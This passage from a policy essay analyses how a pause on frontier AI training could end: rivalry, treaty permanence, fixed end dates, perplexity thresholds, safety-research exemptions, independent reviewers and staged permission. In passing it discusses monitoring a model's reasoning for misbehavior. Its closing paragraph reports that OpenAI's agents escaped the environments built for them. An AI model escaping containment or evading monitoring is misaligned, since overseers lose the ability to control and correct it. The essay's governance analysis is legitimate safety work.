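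Moratoria that harden usually last for decades rather than forever. The FAA, for example, proposed lifting its supersonic ban after 53 years. A delay that long would be short relative to human history, but a 60-year-old who needed a new treatment would not live to see it end. The disagreement therefore depends both on how long bans last and on how much the interests of future people count.

Advocates of an early pause also reject Bostrom's advice to stop only when a very capable system is ready. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. This is a strong argument for stopping before the last moment, but it does not settle when to stop. Scher and colleagues start from the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Understanding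 as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), that book defends its claim about the danger far more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best remedy and that governments must adopt it now.

### Whether an AI pause would collapse or harden

AI companies already have customers, investors and political allies, who would push for an early end to a pause, as the drilling industry did after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Supersonic airliners and mitochondrial replacement had no large American industry to defend them. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

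Rivalry adds to the pressure against a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), companies might all be safer if they slowed down together, but any company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. According to the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold China back.

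New evidence about AI also arrives much faster than it did about sonic booms or nuclear waste. Amodei says that events over a few months in 2026 convinced him to slow down. A few months without alarming events, or a medical breakthrough in a country that kept developing AI, could reverse opinion just as fast.

A treaty that overcame this rivalry could instead become permanent. Each of the council's two founding members could probably veto an end to the halt. Scher and colleagues want few parties to control changes so that the treaty can adapt, and getting two members to agree is easier than winning the three-quarters majority that the whaling commission requires. But they also suggest that leaders may want to solve unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability before lifting the restrictions. None of these problems has an obvious end, so a government could cite them to prolong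 the halt long after researchers had solved alignment. The treaty countries that stopped dumping radioactive waste at sea also broadened the issues they would consider before lifting their moratorium, and then made it permanent.

The treaty might have to become stricter to have the same effect. Each year, developers have needed about a third as much computation as the year before to train a model of a given ability. At that rate, training that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, so inspectors would have to watch for training runs a hundred times smaller. Eventually they might have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better algorithms partly to avoid this.

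Current AI companies might also come to favor a halt, because they could keep selling their existing models while newcomers were barred from training better ones. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that incumbents would get to write the rules for frontier companies and shut out everyone else. He was criticizing Amodei's speed limit, but a treaty that froze training would protect incumbents much more.

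Rivalry makes a pause by one company or country more likely to collapse than to become permanent. It is a poor reason to expect a treaty to end, because a treaty must suppress rivalry to work at all. Rival nuclear powers have refrained from testing for decades even without a treaty in force, but their weapons laboratories could use simulations instead. Existing AI models are a weaker substitute for better ones than simulations are for nuclear tests, so countries would be more tempted to break an AI treaty.

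### A fixed end date

An end date is the simplest protection against a halt that continues by default. Its main drawback is that the pause may expire before the danger has passed. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Without renewal, it would end too soon if alignment research took longer than five years.

Governments could make a pause renewable, but renewals can become routine, as they did with Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops. Companies could also stockpile chips during a pause and train much larger models as soon as it ended. A licensing system would be a better default, because each large training run would still need approval after the pause expired.

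### A measurable exit test

Pachocki would base the capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know which ones.

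A numerical criterion makes it harder for officials to change the requirements later, but each company trains on different data, so scores from different tests are not comparable. Developers can also make a model more capable after pretraining without changing the perplexity they measured at that stage. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

Even an accurate measure of capability would only show developers when to stop. To lift the limit, they would need a separate test of whether they could monitor the model. Pachocki suggests developing an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but developers would have to agree in advance on what counts as success. If they set the standard too high, the limit could resemble Britain's earthquake rule for fracking, which was easy to measure but nearly impossible to work under.

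### Protected safety research

A complete research ban could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for safety researchers, so much useful work could continue without training stronger ones. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety research for this reason.

Exempting safety research from a pause creates a loophole. Research that helps people understand a model may also help them improve it, and Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Regulators could require companies to register exempt projects in advance and keep records of the computing power they use, but that would slow legitimate safety research as well as work that misuses the exemption.

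Researchers cannot be sure that a method that controls today's models will control a superintelligence, and building one to find out would create the danger they want to avoid. If ending a pause required a complete demonstration of safety, no one could therefore meet that condition. Officials would have to accept indirect evidence and decide in advance how much they need.

### An independent reviewer

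Companies should not be the only judges of whether their pauses can end. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that in practice they have given evaluators less access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will matter much unless someone can act on the results.

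A reviewer that could refuse approval might be too cautious, because it would fear blame for a disaster more than for a needless delay. A secure term of office might help, as it seems to have done for the electricity regulators who were willing to challenge power companies. The reviewer should also have to publish a decision by a set date and explain what evidence would change a refusal. The deadline would make a mistaken approval somewhat more likely, because the reviewer could not wait until every doubt was resolved.

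### Staged permission

OpenAI proposes limits that rise as confidence in safety grows. In a post described by People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, propose that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, so they accept in principle that developers might never get permission for the last stage.

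Stages let people gather evidence from smaller steps, as the graded containment rules did for recombinant DNA. A government could also adopt them gradually. Scher and colleagues would begin their proposed treaty with transparency measures and build up to the full halt. But each step needs new tests and decisions, and companies that have paid for one stage will press for the next.

The larger danger is that a single step takes a model from manageable to uncontrollable. Scientists who studied recombinant DNA could contain their bacteria in a laboratory, but OpenAI's agents found ways out of the environments it had built for them. Smaller steps would add delay and reduce this risk, but they would not remove it, because even Pachocki does not know what his company's models will be able to do at the next level.
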